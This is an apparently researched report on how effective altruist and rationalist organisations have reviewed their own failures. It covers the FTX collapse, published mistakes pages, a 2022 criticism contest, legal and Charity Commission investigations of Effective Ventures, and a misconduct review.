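# How the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities review their own collective failures

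## The communities, the failures they have reviewed, and what a review is for

Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the AI safety community are three overlapping networks of people, many of them in Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area, who hope to do good by careful reasoning and worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Their largest crypto donor turned out to be a fraudster, a research group left some of its former members traumatised, and a fringe faction turned violent. After each, some members tried to work out what had happened and how others in these communities had contributed, through action or neglect.

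A retrospective review is an organised attempt, after a failure, to establish what happened, why, and what should change. Members of these communities mostly call it a "postmortem". They find it hardest to review collective failures, in which many people or organisations contributed to a harm, so no single one is clearly responsible for it.

### Three communities and how they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its co-founders include the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Global health and poverty dominated its early surveys, but its interests have shifted. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which follows survey answers from 2015 to 2024, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey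 first listed them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences, its main website (the EA Forum) and a community health team that deals with misconduct. 80,000 Hours gives career advice. In 2023 both were legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed many EA projects.

The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on clear thinking by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the community's main website, LessWrong, and a conference centre, Lighthaven. From early on, some members have lived together in group houses. The community has close ties to two Bay Area organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does research on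 AI safety. Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* describes the community's borders as blurry and its overlap with effective altruism as large.

The AI safety community is closer to an occupation than a movement. It consists of the researchers and policy people who try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Some came to the work through EA or LessWrong, and others from computer science who want nothing to do with either.

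The same people and the same money recur in these communities. *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (MacAskill, 2023) names seventeen people, including MacAskill himself, who would at least belong on a list of EA's senior figures. All of them had held posts at Open Philanthropy or senior posts at EV. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was then supplying around 70% of the money for EA movement-building, and EV housed most of that work. About thirty senior people usually met once a year. Lower down, the ties are more personal. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people from troubled rationalist groups for the magazine *Asterisk*. The resulting article, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, discloses that the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. They were probably more candid with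 Brennan than they would have been with an outsider. But anyone who reviews these communities from within is likely to be judging friends, landlords or past employers.

### Nobody's job

None of the three communities has a membership list, a government or a court. MacAskill wrote in June 2023 that nobody holds a trademark on the name EA, anyone may call themselves part of the movement, and it has no chief executive. CEA publicly disclaims any wish to control the community. Its community health team is a partial exception on misconduct, though the team knows how little it controls. In a company, the chief executive is ultimately responsible, but in EA, MacAskill wrote, often nobody was formally responsible for what went wrong, or for making sure that someone was. He called EA a "do-ocracy", where things happen because someone takes them on, and when they don't happen, the reason is usually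 that no one tried. A call for "EA" to investigate something is therefore not addressed to anyone in particular.

He also admitted he was nervous that readers would see all this as leaders disowning responsibility. That worry was reasonable, because his own figures fit poorly with the picture of a loose movement. One funder had most of the money and two charities had most of the projects, so together they could presumably have commissioned a review of almost anything, but they had no duty to do so. In setting out the case for more central control, MacAskill listed issues that affect everyone in the movement, including how to handle bad actors and whether to associate with a very public new donor. He suggested that someone willing could set up a team to watch for major risks to the movement.

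The rationalists have even less leadership to appeal to. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky, their closest equivalent to a founder, has kept his distance from their community-building efforts and has shown little interest in leading anyone.

### The collapse of FTX

The bankruptcy of FTX in November 2022 made the issue unavoidable. FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was by then one of the most prominent effective altruists. He often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the EA idea that some people will do the most good by taking highly paid work and donating the proceeds. In *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, written for *Fortune* within days of the crash, Kahn (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's fortune had at one point exceeded $22 billion, all of which he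 had promised to give away.

He did this partly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million. Much of this went to science and pandemic work, but $13.9 million went to CEA and $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic organisation. Longview's listed advisers included both MacAskill, who also advised the Future Fund, and Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. Beckstead is another of the seventeen names on MacAskill's later list. The fund's team resigned together on 11 November 2022. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had been financing the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

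Their doubts were well founded. Bankman-Fried had told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's money. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), he had colleagues alter the exchange's code so that Alameda Research, a trading firm he also founded, could withdraw practically without limit. Billions of dollars in deposits went to Alameda, and he spent them on investments, property, political donations and repaying Alameda's lenders, to whom he gave false financial statements. Prosecutors put the losses at over $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

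A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026), in the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon. In September he petitioned the Supreme Court. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), he argues that the trial judge kept him from showing that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, who have since been repaid with interest. The appeals court had already rejected the no-loss argument, because under a 2025 Supreme Court ruling a person can commit wire fraud without intending any net economic harm. Some also dispute that customers were fully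 repaid, because the bankruptcy valued their claims at crypto prices on the day FTX filed, and prices later rose.

The charges against Bankman-Fried concerned what he did, not what his beneficiaries knew or could have found out. The movement's best-known figures immediately disagreed about that second question. MacAskill wrote that he had been deceived, and that anyone who had engaged in fraud had abandoned the community's principles. Moskovitz thought that EA had either encouraged the behaviour or provided a handy rationalisation for it, and that both were bad.

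### Other occasions for review

FTX was the largest of these failures but not the first. Leverage Research, a group founded in 2011 with links to both EA and the rationalists, broke up in 2019 amid what some former members later described as serious psychological harm. Kerry Vaughan, who left CEA in 2019 and went on to work at Leverage, later publicly criticised MacAskill over FTX, which suggests how small these communities are. People in and around MIRI and CFAR also published accounts of distress there, though Brennan judges that CFAR was never nearly as bad as Leverage, even if it sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists on the rationalist fringe, are connected to six violent deaths.

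The last case is the charge by critics, some of them inside the field, that AI safety work sped up the technology it was meant to make safe, for instance by drawing talent and money towards the companies that build it. If they are right, the harm is far larger than in any of the other cases, but it has no date, no list of victims and no agreed account of how it happened.

### What a review is for

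People who call for a review usually want one or more of four things, and they often don't say which.

One purpose of a review is to establish the facts. Rob Bensinger, a member of the rationalist community, mainly wanted this when he pressed for an FTX inquiry seventeen months after the crash. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger 2024), he asked for a concrete understanding of events and was wary of "vague scapegoating or self-flagellation". A commenter on his post listed questions such an inquiry might settle, beginning with whether Bankman-Fried had shown signs of dishonesty as a student at MIT and, if so, why the effective altruists there had not thought worse of him.

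Others want to find out who was responsible and see that person apologise, resign or lose influence. A third group wants to prevent a repeat, and considers a review a failure if it doesn't lead to a changed rule, such as a requirement that large donors disclose their accounts before a charity accepts their money. The fourth purpose is to restore trust among members who feel misled and outsiders who have begun to equate effective altruism with fraud.

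These purposes conflict. Suppose the trustees of a charity want to know whether anyone had doubts about a crooked donor, and promise their staff that nothing they say will count against them. The staff talk, and the trustees learn that a manager held back a warning for a year. They can now write a rule to stop it happening again. But they can't discipline the manager, and the people who lost money and wanted someone held accountable receive a report that names nobody. Without the promise, the manager would have hired a lawyer and said nothing, and there might have been no report.

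Finding facts and restoring trust can conflict just as easily, as they did in the comments on Bensinger's post. One commenter argued that Bankman-Fried had left the movement with a public relations problem that an investigation could only make worse. Outsiders would not believe an internal inquiry that cleared everybody, and an inquiry that found fault would do damage out of proportion to the fault. Another commenter answered that the point of investigating FTX was to prevent further harm to the world, that EA's reputation was secondary, and that putting reputation first was close to the kind of reasoning that had produced FTX. The first commenter replied that damage to EA was damage to the world, since the world would lose the good that EA does. Both were arguing in good faith, but they had different kinds of review in mind.

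### Cause, fault and change

A second confusion is about what a review should ask. In the same discussion, a commenter distinguished three questions: "did we play a causal role here?", "did we foreseeably screw up?" and "should we do things differently going forward?" People regularly answer one of these and believe they have answered all three.

Another commenter set out what they saw as the strong case for EA's responsibility, without quite endorsing it. In this account, EA promoted earning to give and later did too little to move away from it. Bankman-Fried adopted a reckless form of the idea, chasing the highest expected return regardless of the risk of ruin. He advertised this as effective altruism, EA organisations took his money, and those who thought him reckless kept quiet or went unheard. If all of that is accurate, the movement helped to cause what happened by shaping his ideas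 and lending him its good name. MacAskill conceded something similar in the first week, when he wrote that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting.

People can contribute to a rare disaster through bad luck without being at fault. Bensinger pointed out that huge numbers of people with money at stake also failed to spot the fraud, so it is not surprising that charities missed it. People can also be at fault without having caused much. One participant thought the worst thing EA leaders had done was to say nothing publicly after hearing of Bankman-Fried's bad behaviour in Alameda's early days. The participant thought speaking up probably would not have stopped the fraud, but that the silence could more easily have been recognised as wrong at the time than anything written about earning to give.

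The decision to change something now does not depend on either answer. If the apparent triumph of earning to give ended in one of the largest frauds on record, the movement had probably underrated the idea's risks, and it has reason to review its advice even if better advice would not have changed what Bankman-Fried did. One contributor compared this to the debate after a school shooting, in which people can reasonably discuss measures that would not have stopped that gunman, as long as nobody claims they would have.

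## Published mistakes pages and criticism contests

Neither EA's mistakes pages nor its 2022 criticism contest was prompted by a crisis. Long before FTX collapsed, some EA organisations were publishing lists of what they had got wrong and what they had changed as a result, usually on a standing mistakes page on their own websites. In 2022 three people also ran a contest, open to anyone inside or outside the movement, that paid for criticism of it.

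### Who writes the pages and what gets on them

GiveWell, which researches global health charities and advises donors on where to give, has kept the fullest mistakes page. Its staff list eleven major issues and more than thirty smaller ones, the earliest from 2006. To be listed, an error should have been preventable, affect how much people can rely on GiveWell's work, and have taught the staff something they acted on. GiveWell tries especially hard to include anything that might make a donor reconsider, and leaves out errors that mainly reduced its productivity or growth. Readers can write in to propose additions. Staff last updated the page in November 2025, and several older versions are still online.

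Old versions of GiveWell's mistakes page are useful because the rules for what it lists have changed. An early version described the page simply as a log of mistakes, strategies GiveWell should have planned differently, and lessons. At that time, GiveWell counted "poor research time allocation" in 2011 among its major issues. That item is no longer listed, presumably because wasted research time is a loss of productivity.

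The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* is organised by project. Under most headings, staff explain how CEA fell short and what they did about it or how things stand now. In 2016, after committing to a large conference and selling too few tickets, CEA staff invented deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who had not checked them, which CEA now thinks was dishonest. The page also lists smaller mistakes, such as a staff member forgetting for 36 days to check an inbox for conference applicants. CEA invites suggestions and warns readers that the page mostly covers harm to outsiders and may have missed errors from before the current staff arrived. CEA last updated the list in January 2024 and has since added a notice that it no longer actively maintains the page.

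The entries in 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* come from the organisation's periodic reviews of its own work, the earliest from 2012. Staff stopped updating the page in early 2023 and now refer readers to the reviews themselves. Other organisations have adopted the idea. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income and which CEA ran until 2020, introduces its own *Our mistakes* list in nearly the same words as CEA. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, followed with *Our Mistakes* (2022). It credits other EA groups with the inspiration and was still updating its list in July 2025.

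### From error to change

One entry on GiveWell's mistakes page has been open for most of a decade. In early 2016, GiveWell's researchers began reviewing the evidence on many health programmes to decide which deserved closer study. They left most of this work in internal documents because preparing it for publication would have taken time from new research. GiveWell doubted that publishing it would have changed its recommendations. But in 2018 it listed the backlog as a substantial failure of transparency, because outsiders could not check the reasoning and writing up research had sometimes changed GiveWell's conclusions.

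In a December 2018 note, GiveWell said it planned to make progress in 2020. Its next note, dated September 2023, admitted that it had posted no update in 2020 and listed three changes: a public page for every grant it recommends, short notes on why it had dropped a programme, and internal deadlines. By November 2025 GiveWell had nearly doubled its publishing volume in a year, and researchers had to have a first draft of the public page ready when they asked for approval of a grant. But it reported that 22 grant pages were still unpublished after three months, eight of them for grants more than six months old. GiveWell dates each note and leaves the old ones up, so anyone can see that it missed the update and has only partly fixed the problem.

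An outsider found the error that 80,000 Hours ranked as its most important of 2019. The organisation measured its success largely by the careers it had changed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people behind its best examples and asked in detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it much less credit than it had claimed, and Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated its impact on these careers by a factor of two. Staff spent about one person-year designing two new evaluation systems, one of which was still unfinished when they wrote the entry. They now require stronger evidence before claiming to have changed a career. The entry is good, but the mistakes page only recorded an error found by someone whose employer 80,000 Hours could hardly ignore.

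CEA publicly promised a detailed review of its Pareto Fellowship but never produced one, and its mistakes page has only a few paragraphs on the subject. The fellowship was a 2016 programme for promising students and people early in their careers. Two CEA staff in the US ran it with little supervision. Leverage Research and a sister organisation provided the location and much of the teaching, which some participants had not expected. Some applicants said their interviews were unprofessional and made them deeply uncomfortable. CEA now counts both the promise of a review and the failure to keep it as mistakes, and thinks too much time has passed for a review to be worth the effort.

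### The 2022 criticism contest

In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered $100,000 in prizes for critical work on EA's ideas, organisations or habits. The contest's name also mentioned "red teaming", which means building the strongest case against a plan or belief, whatever one thinks of it. Vaintrob worked at CEA, and the other two at research and grantmaking groups close to the movement. They planned prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and offered a further $100,000 for anything likely to cause a very significant change of course. The judges, several of whom worked for CEA or its funders, were to consider how far each piece had changed their minds about something important.

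The prize money came from a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund.

The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave 31 of them a total of $120,000. Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for two linked pieces. Bates had rebuilt the model GiveWell uses to compare charities, and criticised it for not analysing how uncertain its results were. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for an essay on the ethics of bringing new people into existence. Seven runners-up received $5,000 each. Nobody won the extra $100,000. One judge, who read 170 entries, thought that the contest had gone very well but that most people made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011.

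At least two organisations responded in substance. One runner-up was a long critique of CEA's community-building work by a pseudonymous writer, who had shown drafts to CEA staff. Within days of publication, CEA updated its mistakes page to cover a number of the problems, apparently including the Pareto Fellowship, and the page still links to the critique. GiveWell responded to a $1,000 entry whose three authors had argued that its estimates for deworming programmes didn't sufficiently account for benefits fading over time. A GiveWell researcher agreed that accounting for this would lower the estimated value of deworming, and estimated that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. That year GiveWell also launched its own contest for critiques of its calculations. In 2023 it red-teamed its four top charities, and it later reported progress on the problems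 it had found, though it is unclear whether the earlier contest influenced this work.

Both responses addressed specific faults that a single organisation could correct alone. The contest did much worse at examining the danger from its own source of money. None of the winning pieces was about Bankman-Fried, but one losing entry was. Its author argued that 80,000 Hours had a conflict of interest when it wrote favourably about a man who funded so much of the movement, and that EA was failing to identify or publicise such conflicts. A judge later recommended reading it, with some doubts about its claims. In a comment on the winners' announcement, another reader wished that somebody had entered a piece on whether Bankman-Fried's fortune came partly from fees on scams and money laundering.

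The rules may have discouraged such entries. Vaintrob and colleagues had cautioned entrants against criticising a specific person's actions or questioning that person's motives, especially without asking first, and suggested taking complaints about individuals to CEA's community health team. This was a sensible way to keep a public contest civil, but it also steered people away from writing about the conduct of individuals, which turned out to matter most.

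### What the pages recorded about FTX

80,000 Hours added an entry on FTX to its mistakes page before it stopped updating the page. In the entry, it admitted that it had presented Bankman-Fried on its website as a good example of earning to give and had interviewed him on its podcast, and said it deeply regretted featuring him so prominently. Staff removed most references to him but left two pages up, with notes, for the public record. They also changed how they vet such stories but didn't explain how. A few months later, in an article on how its advice had changed, 80,000 Hours (2023) acknowledged that it had linked its reputation with his.

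AnonymousEAForumAccount, who had also criticised CEA in the contest, objected in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024) that this account left out Bankman-Fried's donations to 80,000 Hours. According to the organisation's website, he gave it between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, roughly a tenth or more of the £1 million or so it had raised in total by the end of 2016. In May 2017 he was one of its four largest donors. AnonymousEAForumAccount saw nothing wrong in accepting the gifts, but argued that people tend to favour those who pay for their work, so a reader who doesn't know about the donations can't properly judge why staff trusted him. The donations were public on another part of the same website, but an explanation of how 80,000 Hours came to promote him ought to have included them.

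CEA's page drew a more basic objection from AnonymousEAForumAccount, who found it bizarre that its section on FTX implied no related mistakes by CEA or its staff. The section is two paragraphs long and lists no mistake by CEA. In the first paragraph, CEA writes that the conduct of executives associated with EA had caused it, among others, to reflect on the principles it promotes. In the second, it reports that Mintz, a law firm hired by Effective Ventures, found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. The section doesn't mention that Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to CEA, had worked there for about two months and had sat on its board.

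Even if CEA didn't know about the crime, it could have made many smaller errors of the kind a mistakes page is meant to record. Its page has an entry about a neglected inbox. By that standard, it could surely have written something about its dealings with a former trustee who turned out to be a fraudster, if only about how it had checked him. CEA did admit one fault in the aftermath. In early 2023, as members argued over FTX and other scandals, posts about the community crowded out other subjects on the EA Forum. CEA concluded that it had done too little about this trend, which began in 2022, and moved those posts from the front page to their own section.

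A commenter on the July 2024 post assumed that lawyers had advised people to keep quiet at first. Such advice may explain the sparse wording of 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for the omissions that remained in 2026. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' entry still did not mention the early donations, and in September CEA's page still listed no FTX mistake of its own.

### Errors that belong on nobody's page

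80,000 Hours could add the missing donations in an afternoon, but other gaps would remain however diligent the staff were, because the organisation that made a mistake decides whether it was one and how to describe it. GiveWell's rule that a mistake should have led to meaningful change is a reasonable way to keep the list useful, but it excludes any error that GiveWell hasn't noticed or hasn't acted on. Organisations also find it easier to admit their former staff's mistakes. By the time CEA published its accounts of the invented deadlines and the Pareto Fellowship, the staff responsible had left. An exception is CEA's statement that Julia Wise, its contact person for community problems, twice accidentally broke a confidence.

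A failure shared by several organisations is even harder to record. Suppose three charities accept money from the same donor, each reassured that the other two have done so. Nobody has checked the donor, but none of the charities has done anything it would recognise as a mistake, so even a careful mistakes page might not mention it. Something like this probably happened with FTX. The same commenter thought that no EA group would have seen it as its job to spend even $60,000 investigating the company. In the commenter's view, Open Philanthropy did not consider this its responsibility, and CEA was taking FTX's money.

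For ordinary errors, though, mistakes pages have several advantages. Staff can write an entry in a few paragraphs, whereas CEA cited limited staff capacity as its reason for not publishing full evaluations of several projects it had closed. Regular lists also include faults that nobody would commission an inquiry into, such as unread forms or late grants. Publishing a page, which most charities don't do, also lets critics point out what is missing, as AnonymousEAForumAccount did with CEA's.

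The benefits depend on someone maintaining the page, and GiveWell has more reason than most to do so, since it asks donors to trust its calculations. It has also begun reviewing grants two or three years after making them, to see whether they did what it had predicted. It published the first results, *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, on 9 July. On 21 July staff discovered that they had miscalculated one grant's impact, so they rechecked the other review, corrected the post and added a note about the error at the top.

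## Investigations by lawyers and by the UK charity regulator

An outside investigator leaves an organisation's staff with less say over what counts as a mistake, though whoever hires the investigator still chooses the questions and usually decides what to publish. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures (EV), the paired charities behind CEA and 80,000 Hours, commissioned two investigations from law firms, one into its dealings with FTX and one into sexual misconduct by a trustee. The charity regulator for England and Wales also opened an inquiry, which EV had not asked for.

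### The Mintz investigation

EV hired the law firm Mintz shortly after the collapse. Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent eleven years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. Halperin (2023) wrote on the EA Forum that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people who knew about EV's relationship with FTX and Alameda.

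Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023, later said that the people behind the investigation wanted different things from it. EV's leaders did not know what had happened at FTX or whether the bankruptcy estate would sue, and they wanted the facts in case it did. They also knew that the regulator looks more kindly on charities that investigate themselves. Some wanted to find out whether anyone at EV had been involved in wrongdoing or had done anything else that should disqualify them from an influential position. This last aim was fairly close to what many members of the movement wanted from a review.

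The public learned only that there was no evidence anyone at EV knew of the fraud, a finding CEA repeats on its mistakes page. Robinson announced it in December 2023, in Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, and said that it covered EV's trustees and the leaders of its projects. Halperin confirmed this the next day. He added that it fitted the evidence at Bankman-Fried's trial, where three executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. That testimony is good support for the finding because EV had no part in it. But EV published nothing on whether its staff had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried or failed to check him. Halperin also praised the EV staff he had met for their commitment to the EA mission, which probably did not reassure anyone who doubted that a firm paid by EV could be independent of it.

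Robinson gave two reasons for publishing nothing more. Some witnesses had not agreed to let EV publish what they had said in confidence, and disclosure might waive legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients out of court. He acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern and promised to share other lessons. By October 2024, when he published them, EV had settled with the FTX estate and the regulator had closed its inquiry, so privilege probably mattered less. EV still did not plan to release any details. Protecting witnesses is a good reason to withhold their statements, but not to withhold the questions EV had asked Mintz to answer.

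Without that list, people who followed the matter closely have disagreed about how broad the investigation was. Rebecca Kagan, who was on the American board when the investigation began and later resigned over the handling of FTX, called it narrow and said it was mainly about EV's legal exposure in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024). Rob Bensinger at first described it in much the same way, but then wrote in a comment on Kagan's post that he might have overstated how narrow it was. He now understood that the main goal had been to reduce EV's legal exposure, but that the lawyers had covered a somewhat wider range of topics for that purpose, possibly including conflict-of-interest policies. He could not be sure, because EV had not shared the details.

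Robinson, Halperin and MacAskill all described the subject of the lawyers' investigation as the relationship between EV and FTX. MacAskill did so on a podcast, and AnonymousEAForumAccount argued in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* that his description could mislead listeners if the lawyers had only been asked whether anyone at EV knew of the crime.

All of these descriptions could be accurate. Lawyers preparing a client for a lawsuit may read widely and advise the client on several weaknesses without being asked to judge whether its leaders behaved sensibly. Mintz most likely collected broad evidence for a fairly narrow purpose.

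Accounts also differ slightly on when the investigation ended. Robinson put it in September 2023, while Bensinger wrote that it ended "back in the summer". The date matters a little because EV had stopped some people from speaking publicly about FTX during the investigation. EV commissioned the investigation, so its date of September is more likely to be right, though the two dates may differ by only a few weeks. If so, EV took about three months to announce the result, which it did alongside the settlement.

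Robinson put the legal fees for the investigation and related work at more than $750,000, not counting EV staff time. EV's boards presumably learned much more from the investigation than everyone else did.

### The statutory inquiry

On 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, EV's British charity, EV UK, sent the Charity Commission a serious incident report, which charities use to notify the regulator of events that threaten their money, work or reputation. EV UK disclosed that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates, and that two of its trustees had connections with them. Effective Ventures later told its supporters that these trustees were Nick Beckstead and Will MacAskill, who both had roles at the FTX Foundation. When the Commission asked for more information, the trustees replied that they had excluded colleagues with conflicts of interest from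 decisions about the bankruptcy.

On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation under section 46 of the Charities Act 2011. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the inquiry examined whether the charity's assets were at risk and whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect them. It also examined how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest. The Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents and information from the trustees and from third parties.

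The Commission found that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly in handling the FTX funds. They ringfenced the money, and the National Crime Agency granted them a defence against money laundering, which protects people who report that property they need to deal with may be criminal. The trustees later took independent legal advice, reached a settlement and returned about $4.2 million. The Commission had no part in the negotiations.

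The Commission was more critical of how EV UK had been run before the crash. Two trustees had ties to the FTX Foundation, which funded EV UK, and it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise a conflict of interest, and until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. EV UK had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Even so, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

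The inquiry also grew after the trustees filed a second report on 12 February 2023, about a past safeguarding incident involving a former trustee before he joined the board. The Commission did not name him, but Owen Cotton-Barratt had resigned on 11 February after reports of sexual misconduct. The trustees investigated and found no wider pattern within the charity. The Commission thought their revised safeguarding policies were generally sound but could go further, and in January 2024 it gave them formal advice.

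The Commission closed the inquiry on 22 May 2024, seventeen months after opening it, by publishing its report. AnonymousEAForumAccount gave December 2023 as the end date, apparently by mistake. In its press release, the Charity Commission (2024) said it had found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees. Effective Ventures (2024) fairly described this as a finding of "no wrongdoing". It also welcomed the conclusion that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", where "these things" refers, in the Commission's report, to weaknesses in the charity and its governance.

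The inquiry covered only the British charity. The two charities together repaid the FTX estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and the American one must have received more than four-fifths of that. The Commission examined how trustees protected the funds after the collapse but made no finding on how they had checked FTX before accepting the money, so its report contains no judgement on whether EV should have been more suspicious of its donor.

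### What changed at Effective Ventures

In October 2024 Robinson published a long account of EV's reforms. He wrote that FTX led directly to some of them, that others came from the general scrutiny that followed, and that a few had nothing to do with FTX.

| Change | What EV did | Cause, according to Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Appointed one for each charity, in November 2022 and January 2023; volunteer boards had previously made the main decisions | FTX exposed the need, though the change would have been wise earlier |
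| Donor checks | Began checking the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 | FTX |
| Settlement | Repaid all the money it had received from FTX in 2022 | FTX |
| Financial controls | Tightened budgeting and expenses, and required projects to keep reserves | Scrutiny after FTX |
| Conflicts of interest | Introduced disclosure forms, annual reminders and a question before each board vote | Weak enforcement of an existing policy, with trustees' FTX ties as his example |
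| Whistleblowing | Made the policy easier to find, and added contacts and anonymous forms | No single event |
| Sexual misconduct policy | Added contacts and clarified when to escalate a complaint | Reports about Cotton-Barratt, not FTX |
| Separation of the two charities | Wrote a formal agreement on how they work together | Attention to governance after FTX, not FTX itself |
| Board membership | Replaced every member of both boards | Several, including FTX recusals, burnout, misconduct and disagreement |
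| Closure | Began turning all its projects into independent organisations | Mainly the projects' own wishes and the risks they shared |

Robinson thought that the donor checks, the reform most plainly caused by FTX, would probably not have caught FTX. EV's screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour, so it may miss a fraudster whom nobody has caught. He thought EV would have needed at least expert audits of FTX's finances to find the fraud. The checks have led at least one project to decide not to seek money from someone.

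The financial controls addressed a fault that was entirely EV's own. In 2022 some of its projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they were spending EV's general funds, which nobody had allocated to them. Robinson called this embarrassing and a clear mistake.

He also wrote that EV had not made any of the reforms because the Commission recommended them. This is consistent with the Commission's report, which describes most of the changes as already made. He did not trace any reform to Mintz's findings either, and AnonymousEAForumAccount had asked in vain that summer whether the lawyers' work had led to concrete changes. EV's staff seem to have found most of the problems themselves, while trying to run the organisation through a crisis. The inquiry may have slowed them down a little. One person who wanted a career writing the kind of policies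 EV needed told Robinson that they were reluctant to do it under such close regulatory scrutiny.

The new boards caused the most argument. Robinson, by then also head of CEA, told the *Washington Post* that the organisation had reformed its governance, "replacing leadership on the board and the staff". AnonymousEAForumAccount objected that Kagan had left the board because she thought reform was lacking, so her departure could hardly count as reform. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had asked repeatedly but knew of no staff member who had lost their job over FTX.

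Effective Ventures' (EV's) own announcements support the objection. *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* explains that he had intended for months to leave and still had to sit out a significant proportion of the board's business. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, two more trustees, Claire Zabel and Tasha McCauley, had wanted to leave about a year before they did but stayed to see EV through the crisis. Trustees who stayed out of duty and then left were not removed for poor judgement.

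Robinson explained the departures better in October than in his earlier remark. He listed disagreement with the board and with EA leaders among the reasons, although he did not say who had disagreed. He also said that EV had changed how it chose new trustees. It gave more weight to operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA, sought references beyond those the candidates supplied, and asked project leaders for objections. So the selection of new trustees improved, even if the old ones mostly left for other reasons.

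EV decided to close because of its structure. If one project took money from a criminal, every project faced the legal consequences, and a lawyer's advice to keep quiet applied to all of them. Most of the projects wanted to leave anyway. EV announced the break-up alongside the settlement in December 2023 and expected it to take up to two years, so the reforms have been short-lived at EV. The departing projects can copy EV's policies, but Robinson expected some of them to make significant changes.

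### The misconduct review

EV chose to publish much more about its second investigation by lawyers than about its first. In early 2023 *Time* magazine described, without naming him, a man in EA who had behaved inappropriately towards a woman travelling to a job interview. Julia Wise of CEA's community health team told EV's boards that the man was Cotton-Barratt, then a trustee of EV UK. After he resigned on 11 February, the two charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine his conduct and whether the community health team had acted properly on what it knew.

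The lawyers interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager Nicole Ross, Toby Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. Only the boards and legal teams of Effective Ventures (EV) have seen the full report. The boards posted a public summary, *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, on the EA Forum in early 2024.

The boards agreed unanimously that Cotton-Barratt had multiple times expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than him, and that several of them were upset by it. Some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate, and in at least one case he kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. The boards called it sexual misconduct that had caused substantial harm. They banned him from EV's activities for two years and required him to complete training before returning. Cotton-Barratt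 accepted that the findings gave a broadly accurate first impression and said he deeply regretted his actions, though he was confused by the finding about unwanted contact.

The findings about the community health team are more useful for preventing a repeat. A woman had complained to Wise in 2021 about events several years earlier. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues. Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman told Wise she felt relieved. Wise also knew of other incidents but treated them as less serious. She was a friend of Cotton-Barratt, and he sat on the board of the charity that legally housed her team.

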